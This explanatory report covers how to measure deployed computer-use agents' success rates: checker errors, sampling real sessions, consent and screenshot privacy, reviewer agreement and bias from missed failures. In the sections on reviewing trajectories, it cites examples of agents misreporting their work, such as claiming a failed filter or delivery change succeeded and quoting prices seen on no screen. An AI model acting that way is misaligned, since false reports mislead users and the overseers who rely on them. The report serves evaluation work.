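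The audit covered only recorded failures, so it didn't measure false passes, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a checker passes 600 of 1,000 runs, a 60% success rate, and 10.7% of the 400 failures were really successes. Adding those 43 runs brings the true rate to 64.3% if all 600 passes are correct, but to only 58.3% if 60 of them are wrong. A company that audits only failures therefore can't tell whether the benchmark's figure is too low or too high.

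Checkers sometimes pass incorrect work. In one OSWorld task, the user says the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. According to Epoch AI, the checker accepts any lower zoom level, including an unreadable 10%. Zhang and colleagues searched for such gaps systematically by introducing small errors into correct solutions, such as a skipped step or a slightly wrong value, and running the official checkers on the results. On 33 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, the checker accepted at least one faulty version, and on those tasks it caught only about half of the faulty versions. On another 23, an agent could get full marks by doing nothing, because the correct solution left the database unchanged and the checker tested only the database.

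They also confirmed defects in the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in real software. One checker gave full marks to a data-processing job that had assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". These tests show that wrong results can pass, but they don't measure how often agents produce such results.

To measure errors in both directions, people have to judge passes as well as failures. Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 web trajectories from agents of late 2024 and early 2025, and compared the labels with the benchmarks' own scores. Their success rates for WebArena, combined with the breakdown by benchmark in *An Illusion of Progress?*, give roughly these numbers per 1,000 runs:

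| | Checker passed | Checker failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success according to experts | 205 | 175 | 380 |
| Failure according to experts | 55 | 565 | 620 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The checker therefore marked about 46% of true successes as failures (the false-fail rate) and about 9% of true failures as successes (the false-pass rate). Dong and colleagues' 21.7% for WebArena is the share of failure verdicts that were wrong, so it corresponds to 175/740, or 24%, in this table rather than to either of those rates. The two studies agree well, but they are not independent, because Dong and colleagues took their web trajectories from the same collection.

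Errors on this scale can change which agent looks better. WebArena's checkers scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), but the experts scored GPT-4o higher (42.3% to 33.3%).

### How good a checker can be

OpenComputer provides the best evidence for checkers. Wei and colleagues had human annotators judge 120 completed trajectories, then scored the same trajectories with their checkers and with a language-model judge, using the same list of conditions for both. The checkers matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%) and the language model on 95 (79%). Much of the difference came from details that are hard to see. In one spreadsheet, the agent had typed "alpha beta" into a single cell instead of putting each word in its own cell, which looks almost right in a screenshot but is obvious in the saved file. A company that already has a good checker would lose accuracy by replacing it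 with a language-model judge like this one.

Raising the checkers' agreement with the annotators from 85.2% to 94.1% took considerable repair work. The team ran an agent on 450 simple practice tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with a language model's. It traced disagreements on 76 tasks to faults in the checkers, and an automated procedure repaired 68 of them. In one case, an agent had correctly tagged three photographs in the program darktable, but the checker looked for the tags in the wrong database file and marked four of the ten conditions as failed.

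The team also kept only tasks whose results a program could verify, and set aside 17 that depended partly on appearance, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. The 94% therefore applies only to checkable tasks, and a company's users also bring tasks that a program can't check.

### Which deployments a program can score

Simple, repeated business tasks with a readable database are the best candidates for automatic scoring. WorkArena's basic tasks fit this description, and its checkers did well in both studies. In AgentRewardBench, the experts agreed with every pass the checkers gave, and the checkers passed 92% of the true successes. WorkArena++ uses the same platform for longer jobs that require planning and reasoning. On these, 17% of the passes were wrong, and the checkers passed only 38.5% of the true successes. A company therefore has to test its checker on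 its own workflow, even if similar checkers have worked well on the same software.

Consider an agent that sets up new employees in an old personnel system that has no programming interface. For each one, a form gives the name, department and start date, and the agent enters them through the screen. After each session, a program reads the system's database. It checks that there is exactly one new record, that the three values match the form, and that no other record has changed. This avoids all five obstacles:

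- The job recurs, so one checker serves thousands of sessions.
- The form states exactly what the company wants.
- The company can read the database in which the result ends up.
- Only one result is correct.
- Any other change to the records during the session is suspect, provided the program can separate the agent's changes from those of other staff.

The program can score every session, so the success rate has no sampling error, only error from the program's own scoring mistakes. To estimate that error, people still need to read a small random selection of both passed and failed sessions. They should also look for mistakes outside the database, such as a welcome email with login details sent to the wrong person. They should repeat these checks after an update to the personnel system, because a change in how it stores data can break the scoring program and make the success rate appear to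 fall overnight.

A general browsing assistant rarely meets these conditions. Its operator may be able to write programs that score sessions for a few frequent requests involving the operator's own services, such as changing a delivery address. But a person still has to read what the agent did in the sessions about the phone bills and the birthday present.

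## How are real sessions sampled, and who may read them?

Reviewers can read only a small share of a browsing assistant's sessions, so the company has to choose which ones they see. If it chooses at random, the success rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate across all sessions. But users can also forbid the company to read their sessions, and sampling the rest at random does not correct for the missing ones.

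### What to count

Before drawing a sample, the company has to define the population, which is the full set of sessions that the success rate will describe, such as "every request that customers sent to version 3.2 of the agent in September". This definition excludes employees' test runs but includes sessions that crashed and sessions that the user stopped halfway. Dropping these sessions because they are awkward to judge can inflate the success rate, since users may have stopped the agent because they saw it going wrong. If users stopped 1,000 of 10,000 sessions and the agent fulfilled 7,650 of the other 9,000, its success rate is 85% without the stopped sessions and 76.5% if they all count as failures.

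The definition also has to cover agents that use the screen only some of the time. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes an agent that prefers a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail), then a browser, and operates desktop applications only as a last resort. If a company counts only the sessions that reached the desktop, and then adds a connector for a popular calendar, it stops counting the calendar requests that now go through the connector. The success rate can then change even though the agent is no better or worse at operating a desktop.

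The company also has to choose a unit to sample, such as the session, the user or the single step. OpenAI counted something close to sessions for the usage limits of an agent it has since withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, only the user's initial request counted toward the limit, not later clarifications or logins, and each run of a scheduled task counted separately.

Retries are harder to classify. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of an agent whose work included summarizing files, found that users' next message repeated the request after 51.5% of failed turns and 12.6% of successful ones. Suppose users bring 1,000 jobs to an agent and it completes 800 at the first attempt. They retry 100 of the 200 failures, and the agent completes 30 of those. The success rate is 830/1,100, or 75%, per request and 830/1,000, or 83%, per job. The company can report either figure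 if it says whether it counted requests or jobs.

### When a few people use the agent most

Heavy users can make the average session very different from the average user's experience. Take an agent with 1,100 users in a month:

| | Users | Sessions per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 80 | 90% |
| Light users | 1,000 | 2 | 60% |

The agent fulfilled 8,400 of 10,000 requests, so its deployment success rate θ is 84%. But if each user's success rate counts equally, the average is 63%. A company that wants to know why new customers leave needs the per-user average, which it can estimate by drawing users at random and reading one random session from each. Subscription plans can contribute to uneven usage. OpenAI's withdrawn agent, for example, allowed 400 requests a month on one plan and 40 on another.

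Counting single steps gives a third result, which usually makes the agent look better. If 99% of an agent's actions are correct and any mistake ruins the job, the agent completes a 100-action session only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Several sessions from one user also carry less information than the same number from different users. A bookkeeper may have the agent copy figures between the same two programs every morning. After reading two of these sessions, a reviewer can guess how the next eight went. If a company reads m sessions from each user, n in total, the variance of its estimate is roughly

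θ(1 − θ)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions from the same user. The extra factor appears because each session resembles the m − 1 others from that user. With 20 users, ten sessions each and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 200 sessions are worth about as much as 54 from different people.

This loss arises when the company draws users first and then reads several sessions from each, which is convenient if it has to ask each user for permission. If it instead draws 200 sessions directly from the month's 10,000, the usual formula without the extra factor holds for that month, even if some users appear twice. That formula understates the uncertainty when the company uses the result to predict next month, because a few heavy users may leave or change what they ask for.

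### The draw, and what goes missing

Drawing sessions at random from the complete list avoids overrepresenting what people do at a particular time, such as Monday morning. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of computer-use agents on software engineering tasks, selected trajectories with a hash, a fixed formula that turns an identifier into a seemingly random number. A company can make its own draw repeatable by hashing its session identifiers, sorting the resulting numbers, and taking the first 200. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same sessions, so they would notice if someone had replaced an embarrassing one.

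Some of the chosen sessions will be unreadable, and the company has to record how many and why. Suppose it draws 250 sessions, of which 15 have damaged recordings and another 35 have been deleted by users, and reads the remaining 200. The agent succeeded in 160 of these, or 80%. If all 50 missing sessions were failures, the success rate among the 250 would be 64%, and if all were successes, it would be 84%. Drawing 50 replacements would bring the number of sessions read to 250, but the replacements would also come only from sessions that had not been deleted or damaged.

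### Reading more of the sessions that matter

A simple random sample may contain few sessions of a kind the company cares about. Suppose an agent had 9,000 short sessions and 1,000 long ones last month, and the company can read 400. A simple random sample would include about 40 long sessions, enough to estimate their success rate only to within about 15 percentage points. In stratified sampling, the company divides the sessions into groups, called strata, and samples separately from each. It could read 200 short and 200 long sessions, which would narrow the margin of error for the long ones to about seven points.

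Say the reviewers find that the agent succeeded in 180 of the short sessions (90%) and 100 of the long ones (50%). Pooling the 400 verdicts gives 280/400, or 70%. This is far too low, because long sessions make up half of the sample but only a tenth of real use. The correct estimate weights each stratum by its share of the population:

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86

Equivalently, each session the reviewers read represents N/n sessions, where N is the size of its stratum and n is the number they read from it. A short session represents 45 sessions and a long one represents 5, so the estimated number of successes is 180 × 45 + 100 × 5 = 8,600 out of 10,000.

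The equal split makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, because half of the sessions the company reads are long ones, which make up only a tenth of all its sessions. The margin of error is about 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 for a simple random sample of 400. Reading 360 short and 40 long sessions would reduce the margin to 3.2 points, but the company would again know little about the long ones.

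*CUA-SWE* used weights of this kind. From 2,040 benchmark runs, it selected 214 trajectories to annotate, taking up to two failures and one success for each combination of model, task type and test condition. Failures made up 72% of this sample by design, so the study weighted each trajectory by N/n when analyzing which factors were associated with success. It could sort runs by outcome because the results were already known. A company reading real sessions does not know the outcomes beforehand, so it has to sort by something it can already see, such as length, application or whether the agent reported success.

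### Complaints and flagged sessions

Reviewing sessions that users complained about, or that an automatic monitor flagged, is a good way to find faults. Engineers can learn what to repair from twenty complaints about the same date picker, but not how often the agent fails. A user who never noticed that dinner will cost $55 a head doesn't complain, and another may complain about a session in which the agent did exactly what he asked.

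Monitors miss things too, and different monitors flag different sessions. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, at least one component of the system flagged 55 of 107 sessions, while the component that monitored execution flagged only six. A team relying on that component would not have looked at the other 49. A flag isn't proof of failure, but the failure rate among flagged sessions depends on which monitor flagged them.

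Flagged sessions can contribute to a success rate if the company knows the probability with which it selected each session. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 sessions. Reviewers read 100 of these at random and find 40 successes. They also read 200 of the 9,500 unflagged sessions and find 180 successes. The general formula, which statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is

estimate of θ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

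where N is now the size of the whole population, yᵢ is the outcome of session i (1 or 0), and πᵢ is the probability that the session would enter the sample. The sum runs over the sessions that reviewers read. Here π is 100/500 for a flagged session and 200/9,500 for an unflagged one, so the estimate is (40 × 5 + 180 × 47.5)/10,000, or 87.5%. The flagged sessions alone would have suggested 40%. They would also have missed about three quarters of the failures, since an estimated 950 of the 1,250 occurred in unflagged sessions.

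The formula doesn't work when complaints determine which sessions are reviewed, because π is unknown. Users decide whether to complain, and for some failures the probability that they will is zero. A company can instead treat the sessions with complaints as one stratum and draw a second sample from the rest. The insurance and cloud teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did something similar by reviewing a random share of high-confidence responses along with the doubtful ones.

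### A documented production sample

*CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) describes a sample of live traffic from a support assistant at Dell Technologies that answers business customers' questions about things like repair cases and warranties. The assistant is not a computer-use agent, and its records are text rather than screenshots.

The plan is to sample 400 production traces, stratified by what the user wanted, the type of response and how closely the question resembled one of 30 reference questions. The sample oversamples hard cases, such as requests that the assistant's planning component handled badly. At least 150 traces must concern a specific case, device or order, because the researchers expected automated judges to make most of their mistakes on those traces. They chose 400 partly to have enough data to compare two judging methods, which is a different goal from estimating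 a success rate.

Chhabra and colleagues published a protocol in which two experts label each trace and a third settles disagreements, but they published no human verdicts from it. They also gave no stratum sizes or selection probabilities, so even with the verdicts, an outsider could not calculate the assistant's overall success rate. An unweighted average would give the hard cases too much influence.

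To protect customers, the protocol removes or scrambles identifiers, paraphrases free text, and excludes any trace in which a check still finds personal data. This is feasible for text but harder for screenshots, because personal data can appear anywhere in them, in any layout, and an image can't be paraphrased.

### What the screenshots show, and who may see them

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a flight confirmation in her email. The screenshot of her inbox may also show a message from her sister about a biopsy, a payslip and the last four digits of a bank card. Anthropic warns that its desktop agent can see anything visible on the screen, including private information "belonging to you or others". The user can agree to let a reviewer read the session, but her sister hasn't agreed to have her message read.

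Google is unusually explicit about human review. Gemini can operate some Android apps to place orders or book rides, and it takes screenshots while it works. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying questions and answers state that trained reviewers look at these screenshots if the user leaves the Keep Activity setting on. People may review data to measure performance, among other purposes, so Google would be allowed to calculate a success rate from human review. Users can turn the setting off, but Google may still have people review chats for safety. Deleting the history does not delete chats that reviewers have already read.

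For its withdrawn agent, OpenAI let a limited number of staff and outside contractors see screenshots to investigate abuse, help users, handle legal matters or improve its models. On its help page, OpenAI said it used screenshots to improve models both "unless you have opted out" and "if you've opted in". The difference affects who ends up in a sample, because many people never change a default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes an opt-out for individual accounts, which covers new conversations only. In the company's current tools, the same account settings apply to website information, according to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, and to screenshots from desktop apps, according to *Computer Use*, OpenAI's guide for the coding tool Codex. Neither guide mentions human review of sessions.

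By default, Anthropic employees cannot open consumers' conversations unless a user shares one as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy. If users allow the company to use their data to improve its models, a small number of staff involved in training may have access to it. The company first separates the data from the user's identity and filters or obscures sensitive details, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* includes data from its Chrome extension in this permission. For developers who build their own agents on its models, Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* sets a shorter default retention period for screenshots than the periods for consumer chats, which The Decoder reported in *Claude users must now opt out to keep their chats out*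 when the company introduced the choice about model training in 2025.

| Service | Condition for using sessions to improve it | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini screen automation | Keep Activity is on | Up to 3 years after review |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | The user's settings permit it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days |
| Anthropic: Chrome extension, consumer plans | The user allows it or sends feedback | Up to 5 years if allowed, otherwise 30 days |
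| Anthropic: computer use for developers | The customer opts in or reports material | 30 days by default |

These rules affect the statistics as well as privacy. Separating sessions from accounts protects users, but the company then can't tell that ten sessions came from the same bookkeeper unless it replaces each account name with a random code. A 30-day limit gives reviewers a month to finish. The record can also have gaps. OpenAI's withdrawn agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, so a reviewer could not see whether the user had corrected a mistake during a login. Anthropic leaves raw content from connectors out of its improvement data, so a reviewer might see the figures that an agent typed into a form but not the document they came from.

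Feedback often lets companies read sessions they otherwise could not. If a user has turned Keep Activity off but sends Google a complaint, Google can review the complaint along with up to 24 hours of the user's earlier chats. For such users, the readable sessions will mostly be those around a complaint, which are the least suitable for estimating a rate.

### How consent changes the result

A consent filter biases the estimate if the agent does better or worse for people who refuse. Suppose 70% of sessions come from users who allow review, and the agent succeeds in 80% of these but only 60% of the others. The true success rate is 74%, while even a perfect random sample of the readable sessions would give 80%. The error is the share of closed sessions multiplied by the difference in success rates:

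0.30 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.06

Reading more sessions does not reduce it. The bias could also run the other way, for instance if cautious users give clearer instructions.

A company can partly correct for this by weighting. It often knows the length of every session and which applications the agent used, even when nobody may look at the screenshots. If long sessions make up 10% of all use but only 5% of the readable sessions, it can give the long sessions more weight, as in the stratified example. This works only if users who consent and users who refuse have the same success rate on sessions of the same length. Without such an assumption, the 80% success rate in the readable sessions shows only that the overall rate is between 56% and 86%.

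A consent setting can also determine who may use an agent. Google offers Gemini Spark, which can complete tasks in a remote browser, only to people who have Keep Activity on. People who refuse Keep Activity therefore can't use Spark, so the setting doesn't separate Spark sessions that reviewers may read from those they may not. A sample can represent Spark's users well and still be weak evidence of how the agent would do for people who refuse the setting.

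Discarding sessions with sensitive screenshots causes a similar problem. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 sessions end in a payment and show a card number, and the agent succeeds in 60% of these and 85% of the others. Its true success rate is 80%. If the company discards every session that shows a card number, the estimate rises to 85%, and nobody checks the sessions in which a mistake could cost money. Blurring the card number and keeping the session is better, but blurring can hide evidence a reviewer needs. If software blurs all email addresses, she cannot tell whether the agent wrote to the wrong person.

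Users also keep some tasks away from agents, and developers encourage this. Anthropic strongly advises against using its desktop agent for financial accounts, legal documents or medical information, and it blocks investment apps by default. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of blind people using computer-use agents in desktop applications, found that some participants avoided banking, passwords and personal documents. Some also gave up on kinds of tasks that had failed before. For example, after trouble with advanced formatting in Microsoft Word, they avoided similar editing in OneNote.

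Such avoidance changes the mix of tasks in deployment, so even a perfect sample would reflect it. It can also make an agent appear to improve. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 searches and 50 of 100 formatting jobs, its success rate is 70%. If users then stop asking for half of the formatting jobs, the rate rises to 77%, although the agent is no better at either task. Reporting the number of requests of each type next to the success rate would reveal this.

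### Has anyone published such a rate?

No company appears to have published a success rate for a deployed computer-use product based on people reading a sample of its users' sessions. A search of research preprints found none, although one may exist in a product announcement or a report shared only with customers. *Are We There Yet?* comes closest, with success rates for tasks that participants chose themselves. But its researchers recruited the participants for a study, and they caution that the rates apply only to tasks people were willing to attempt. Google's reviewers already look at screenshots from real use, and Google could calculate a success rate for consenting users if it sampled sessions with known probabilities and recorded whether the agent fulfilled each request.

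## What does a reviewer do with a trajectory, and how far can the verdict be trusted?

A reviewer works out what the request requires, reads the whole trajectory, and gives an outcome verdict and a process score. Her verdict is useful but far from certain. In the most relevant study, two people gave the same outcome verdict on about 80% of trajectories, and they seem to have missed failures visible in the screenshots. Missed failures make an agent's success rate look higher than it is, and reading more sessions does not correct the error.

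### Reviewing a session step by step

Rosset and colleagues wrote the most detailed guidelines available for judging web agents. Human annotators and an automated judge called the Universal Verifier both used them, and a reviewer of real sessions could apply them in the following order.

The reviewer first reads only the request and writes down what the agent has to achieve. If she looked at the trajectory first, she might choose criteria that fit what the agent happened to do. Rosset and colleagues saw this in a language model that wrote the criteria and applied them in one go, and people may well do the same.

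The criteria should contain only what the user asked for. In one example, the user asked for a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and some songs by the performers from Spotify. An early list of criteria also required ticket prices, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent got 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without the three extra requirements, the same work earned 5 out of 6 and passed.

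An agent should also lose points only once for a mistake. Another user asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands has the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly reported Timberlake's net worth. It lost points for the choice but not for the lookup. The outcome is still a failure because the user received the wrong person's net worth.

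Next, the reviewer reads the trajectory from beginning to end. In *OSReward*, a collection of 1,019 trajectories with human verdicts, annotators read every screenshot and action as well as the agent's written reasoning (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The reasoning makes a long session easier to follow, but it can be wrong. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded.

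She then checks the agent's final message against the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues fail a message for any of these faults:

- **Contradiction.** A research abstract gave an improvement of 2.8%, and the agent reported 6.2%.
- **Fabrication.** The agent quotes a price that appears on no screen.
- **Omission.** Asked for the top hockey team in a conference with two divisions, the agent looked at only one division.

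An agent may still draw a reasonable conclusion from what is missing. If no page of a restaurant's site has a booking button, the agent can report that the restaurant takes no online bookings.

Sun and colleagues count an answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or check it on the screen, even if it is correct. This rule makes sense for training agents because it discourages guessing. But a user who asks for a museum's opening hours and gets the right ones from the model's memory has what she wanted. A company that wants to know how many requests its agent fulfilled has to decide how to count such answers before the review starts.

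For the outcome verdict, Rosset and colleagues assume most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying an extra warranty.

For the process score, the reviewer deducts points for avoidable errors, such as choosing the wrong product, ignoring a filter or giving up after one attempt. She doesn't deduct any for obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a sold-out item or a login page it has no password for.

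Reviewers need to check for side effects separately. A serious side effect lowers the process score more than a trivial one, and almost any material side effect makes the outcome a failure. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of human judgments on desktop trajectories, also requires a successful trajectory to have no harmful side effects. Its annotators largely ignored redundant actions, which they found less harmful than wrong ones and harder to identify reliably. A company could reasonably leave redundant actions off its review form too.

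Finally, somebody has to settle disagreements. Rosset and colleagues had a third person break ties. In OSReward, three people read each trajectory independently, and if they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined it together and decided. Lù and colleagues had the annotators discuss the case. Discussion takes longer than a vote, but it helps when only one person has seen the decisive evidence. If one of three reviewers notices the small print about the trattoria's $55 set menu, the other two will outvote her unless she can show them the screenshot.

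### When process and outcome differ

Suppose a user writes: "Check when my parcel from the bike shop arrives. If it's Thursday, move it to Friday." The agent finds the tracking number in her email and opens the carrier's website, which shows delivery on Thursday. When the agent tries to change the day, the site requires a code sent to the user's phone. The agent stops, tells her the parcel is coming on Thursday, and explains why it could not move the delivery.

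The reviewer has written three criteria. Finding the right parcel is worth 2 points, reporting the right day 3, and moving the delivery 5. The agent meets the first two criteria and earns 5 points. It also gets the 5 points for moving the delivery, because it had no way to get the code and reported the problem clearly. Its process score is therefore 1.0. The outcome verdict is no, since the parcel will still arrive on Thursday.

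The third criterion is conditional. If the parcel had been due on Wednesday, the reviewer would have left that criterion out, and only 5 points would have been available. The agent would have scored 5/5 and also passed on outcome, because the user wanted a change only if the parcel was due on Thursday.

Small differences in what the agent did would change the scores:

| What the agent did | Process score | Outcome |
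|---|---|---|
| Reported that the site wanted a code | 1.0 | no |
| The same, but overlooked a link for changing the day without a code | 0.7 | no |
| Used that link and moved the delivery | 1.0 | yes |
| Moved the delivery, but also signed the user up for a paid membership | 0.7 | no |
| Claimed to have moved the delivery when it had not | 0.5 | no |

The outcome verdicts are fairly easy to agree on. The process score in the second row is harder, because the reviewer has to notice the link and decide how thoroughly the agent should have searched for it. Another reviewer might take off one point instead of three.

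Keeping the two scores apart helps the company decide what to repair. If many sessions resemble the first row, letting the agent ask the user for the code might help, but a better model will not help much. If many resemble the last row, the company should work on the agent itself.

### What Cohen's kappa measures

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of sessions on which two reviewers agree. It can be misleading when most sessions succeed, since two people who passed nearly everything without looking would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

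κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, and pe is the agreement expected by chance if each reviewer kept their own totals of passes and failures but assigned them at random.

Suppose two reviewers agree on 88 of 100 sessions and each passes 85. By chance, both would pass a session with probability 0.85 × 0.85 and both would fail it with probability 0.15 × 0.15, so pe is 0.745. Kappa is then

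(0.88 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.53

If each reviewer passes only 50 sessions, pe is 0.50, and the same 88% agreement gives a kappa of 0.76.

The difference comes from the failures. In the first case, the reviewers failed 21 sessions between them, but both failed only 9 of those. In the second, they failed 56 between them, and both failed 44. A company that wants to find its agent's mistakes should be more worried by the first pair, although their raw agreement is no lower.

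Kappa therefore depends on the agent as well as the reviewers. If an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 85%, kappa can fall even though the reviewers agree as often as before. Kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of sessions each reviewer passed.

### How often reviewers agree

No published study appears to have measured agreement on a sample of real users' sessions with a computer-use agent. The closest evidence comes from 106 benchmark trajectories that Rosset and colleagues had people judge. Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, produced them on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. Annotators from an outside firm, Browserbase, first practiced on ten trajectories with known answers. They then judged the 106 trajectories using a list of criteria without scores, and without seeing any automated verdict.

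The paper reports how well they agreed on 103 trajectories with two raters:

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent achieve the user's goal? | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Did the agent act well? (yes or no) | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Is the process score at least 0.8? | 68.9% | 0.36 |

Two annotators' process scores for the same trajectory differed by 0.21 on average. With a pass mark of 0.8, a difference that large often means one annotator passes the trajectory and the other fails it. The average process score over many sessions is safer to report than the share of sessions above 0.8, because the average doesn't depend on a pass mark.

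Agreement might have been even lower if the annotators had written their own criteria, since two people can interpret the same request differently before they see what the agent did.

Reviewers may agree more about process when the questions are more specific. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labeled individual steps instead of whole runs. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.77. The comparison is imperfect because those agents called search engines and other tools instead of operating a screen, and the annotators first had to pass a proficiency test.

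Reviewers find it harder to agree on why an agent failed. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, three graduate students classified 50 unsafe trajectories. Their labels matched the benchmark's final labels 80% to 88% of the time for the kind of harm, but only 60% to 72% of the time for how the agent had gone wrong. A company should therefore be cautious with a chart that sorts its agent's failures by cause, especially if only one person classified them.

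Two other studies found higher agreement on outcome. Lù and colleagues reported 89.3% for web agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reported 88.4% for agents operating Android phones. Nine graduate students labeled 931 trajectories, with two to four students on each, and discussed their disagreements. Their software played each trajectory as a video and showed the screen before and after every action.

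Neither paper reports a kappa for these verdicts, but the share of trajectories that passed allows a rough estimate. That share was 42.3% in the subset that Lù and colleagues checked and 52.8% in the mobile study.

| Study | Agents | Agreement on outcome | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | Web | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Lù and colleagues | Web | 89.3% | about 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues | Android phones | 88.4% | about 0.77 |

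Shorter sessions may explain part of the mobile study's result. Only 12 of its 931 trajectories had more than 48 screenshots, which is about the length of a typical run in Rosset and colleagues' logs. The mobile study also used graduate students who knew Android well as reviewers, and Lù and colleagues used six researchers who work on web agents. A company that hires outside reviewers might get results closer to Browserbase's.

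Real sessions are probably harder to judge than any of these. For OSReward, Sun and colleagues wrote about 1,500 instructions and kept about 800, removing those that were ambiguous or impossible to answer before they ran any agents. They then discarded runs that websites had blocked and some that were still too flawed to label. If a company discarded its users' unclear requests, it would no longer be measuring the same population of sessions.

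### What happened when people saw an automated verdict

In the second stage of Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators who had already given their own verdicts saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

The obvious explanation is that the annotators had missed failures. One of them described several such cases. A user had asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The agent set the right filters and chose a car, but a cheaper one was visible in the results. In another session, the agent listed services at a parcel pickup point, and the annotator accepted them because they sounded typical of such a place, although none appeared in the screenshots. The annotator concluded that the verifier's comments had made them more cautious about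 "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

The annotators may also have deferred to the verifier. The study had no comparison group that only reread the trajectories, and it did not test how people responded to deliberately wrong verdicts. The direction of the changes proves little, because the verifier had failed about 62% of the trajectories that people first passed but had passed only about 5% of those they failed. In most disagreements, therefore, deferring meant changing a success to a failure.

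Some changes may reflect a stricter standard rather than a missed fact. In one session, the user wanted a weekly house cleaner. The agent selected "weekly" on one site but recommended a cleaner found elsewhere, without confirming that this cleaner offered weekly visits. The annotator came to see this as a failure, but a user who was happy to phone the cleaner and ask might not.

The Porsche case is hard to attribute to deference, because anyone can check the screenshot. People probably did miss failures, but we can't tell from the study how many of the 31 changes were corrections. Researchers could find out by giving annotators some false verdicts. If annotators accepted a false "failure" nearly as often as a true one, deference would explain most of the changes.

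Until somebody does this, a company that shows automated verdicts to its reviewers should record each reviewer's own verdict before showing the automated one, and ask for the screenshot that justifies any change.

The second stage raised agreement between annotators from 79.6% to 82.5% but lowered kappa from 0.57 to 0.53, because they now passed fewer trajectories, which raised the agreement expected by chance. The kappa formula implies a chance agreement of about 53% before and 63% after. If both annotators passed the same share of trajectories, that share fell from about 39% to about 25%. The lower kappa therefore doesn't mean that the annotators had become less consistent.

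### Reviewers can agree and still be wrong

High agreement shows that reviewers apply the same standard in the same way, but two reviewers can agree and still both overlook the same line of small print.

Lù and colleagues' 89.3% figure comes from a second reading of one agent's runs on WebArena, at most 100 of their 1,302 trajectories. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues later reviewed 30 trajectories that the original annotators had labeled successes and judged 8 of them failures. In one of those 8, the user wanted the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but the agent opened an item with a screenshot from a phone.

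Rosset and colleagues call 8/30, or 27%, a false-positive rate, but it is the share of passes that were wrong. The false-pass rate, the share of true failures that a reviewer passes, remains unknown because the expert read no trajectories that the annotators had failed.

The 27% is also uncertain. With only 30 trajectories, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 44%. The figure depends on the judgments of one person, who applied guidelines the original annotators had not used. The sample included only runs in which the agent stopped by itself before reaching the step limit.

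Even so, the effect could be large. Of the collection's 356 successes, 312 are of that kind, and the overall success rate is 27%. If 8 in 30 of the 312 were really failures, about 83 labels would change and the rate would fall to 21%. Any successes mislabelled as failures would raise the rate again, but nobody looked for them.

### How missed failures change the success rate

The effect of reviewers' errors is easy to calculate if their size is known. Let a be the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate, the share of true successes that reviewers fail. The share of sessions they mark as successes is then, on average,

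θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a

Suppose the true success rate θ is 70%. Reviewers recognize every success but miss 20% of the failures, so a is 0.20 and b is 0. They will report

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76

The company would think its agent fails in 24% of sessions when it really fails in 30%. Reading ten times as many sessions would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 30%.

The bias is larger for weaker agents, because they produce more failures for reviewers to miss. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would appear to succeed 44% of the time. The real gap between the two agents is 40 points, but the reviewers would report 32. The better agent still ranks higher, so the ranking is more reliable than either success rate.

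Errors in the other direction can hide the problem. If the reviewers also marked 5% of true successes as failures, they would report a success rate of 72.5%, close to the true 70%, even though many individual verdicts were wrong. Engineers studying the sessions marked as failures would spend some of their time on sessions where the agent had succeeded.

A 20% false-pass rate is plausible. If all 31 changes from success to failure in the Browserbase study were corrections, the annotators had at first passed about a fifth of the failures. The rate was lower if annotators made some of those changes only in deference to the verifier, and higher if the verifier overlooked failures too. Fara-7B is much weaker than current agents, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

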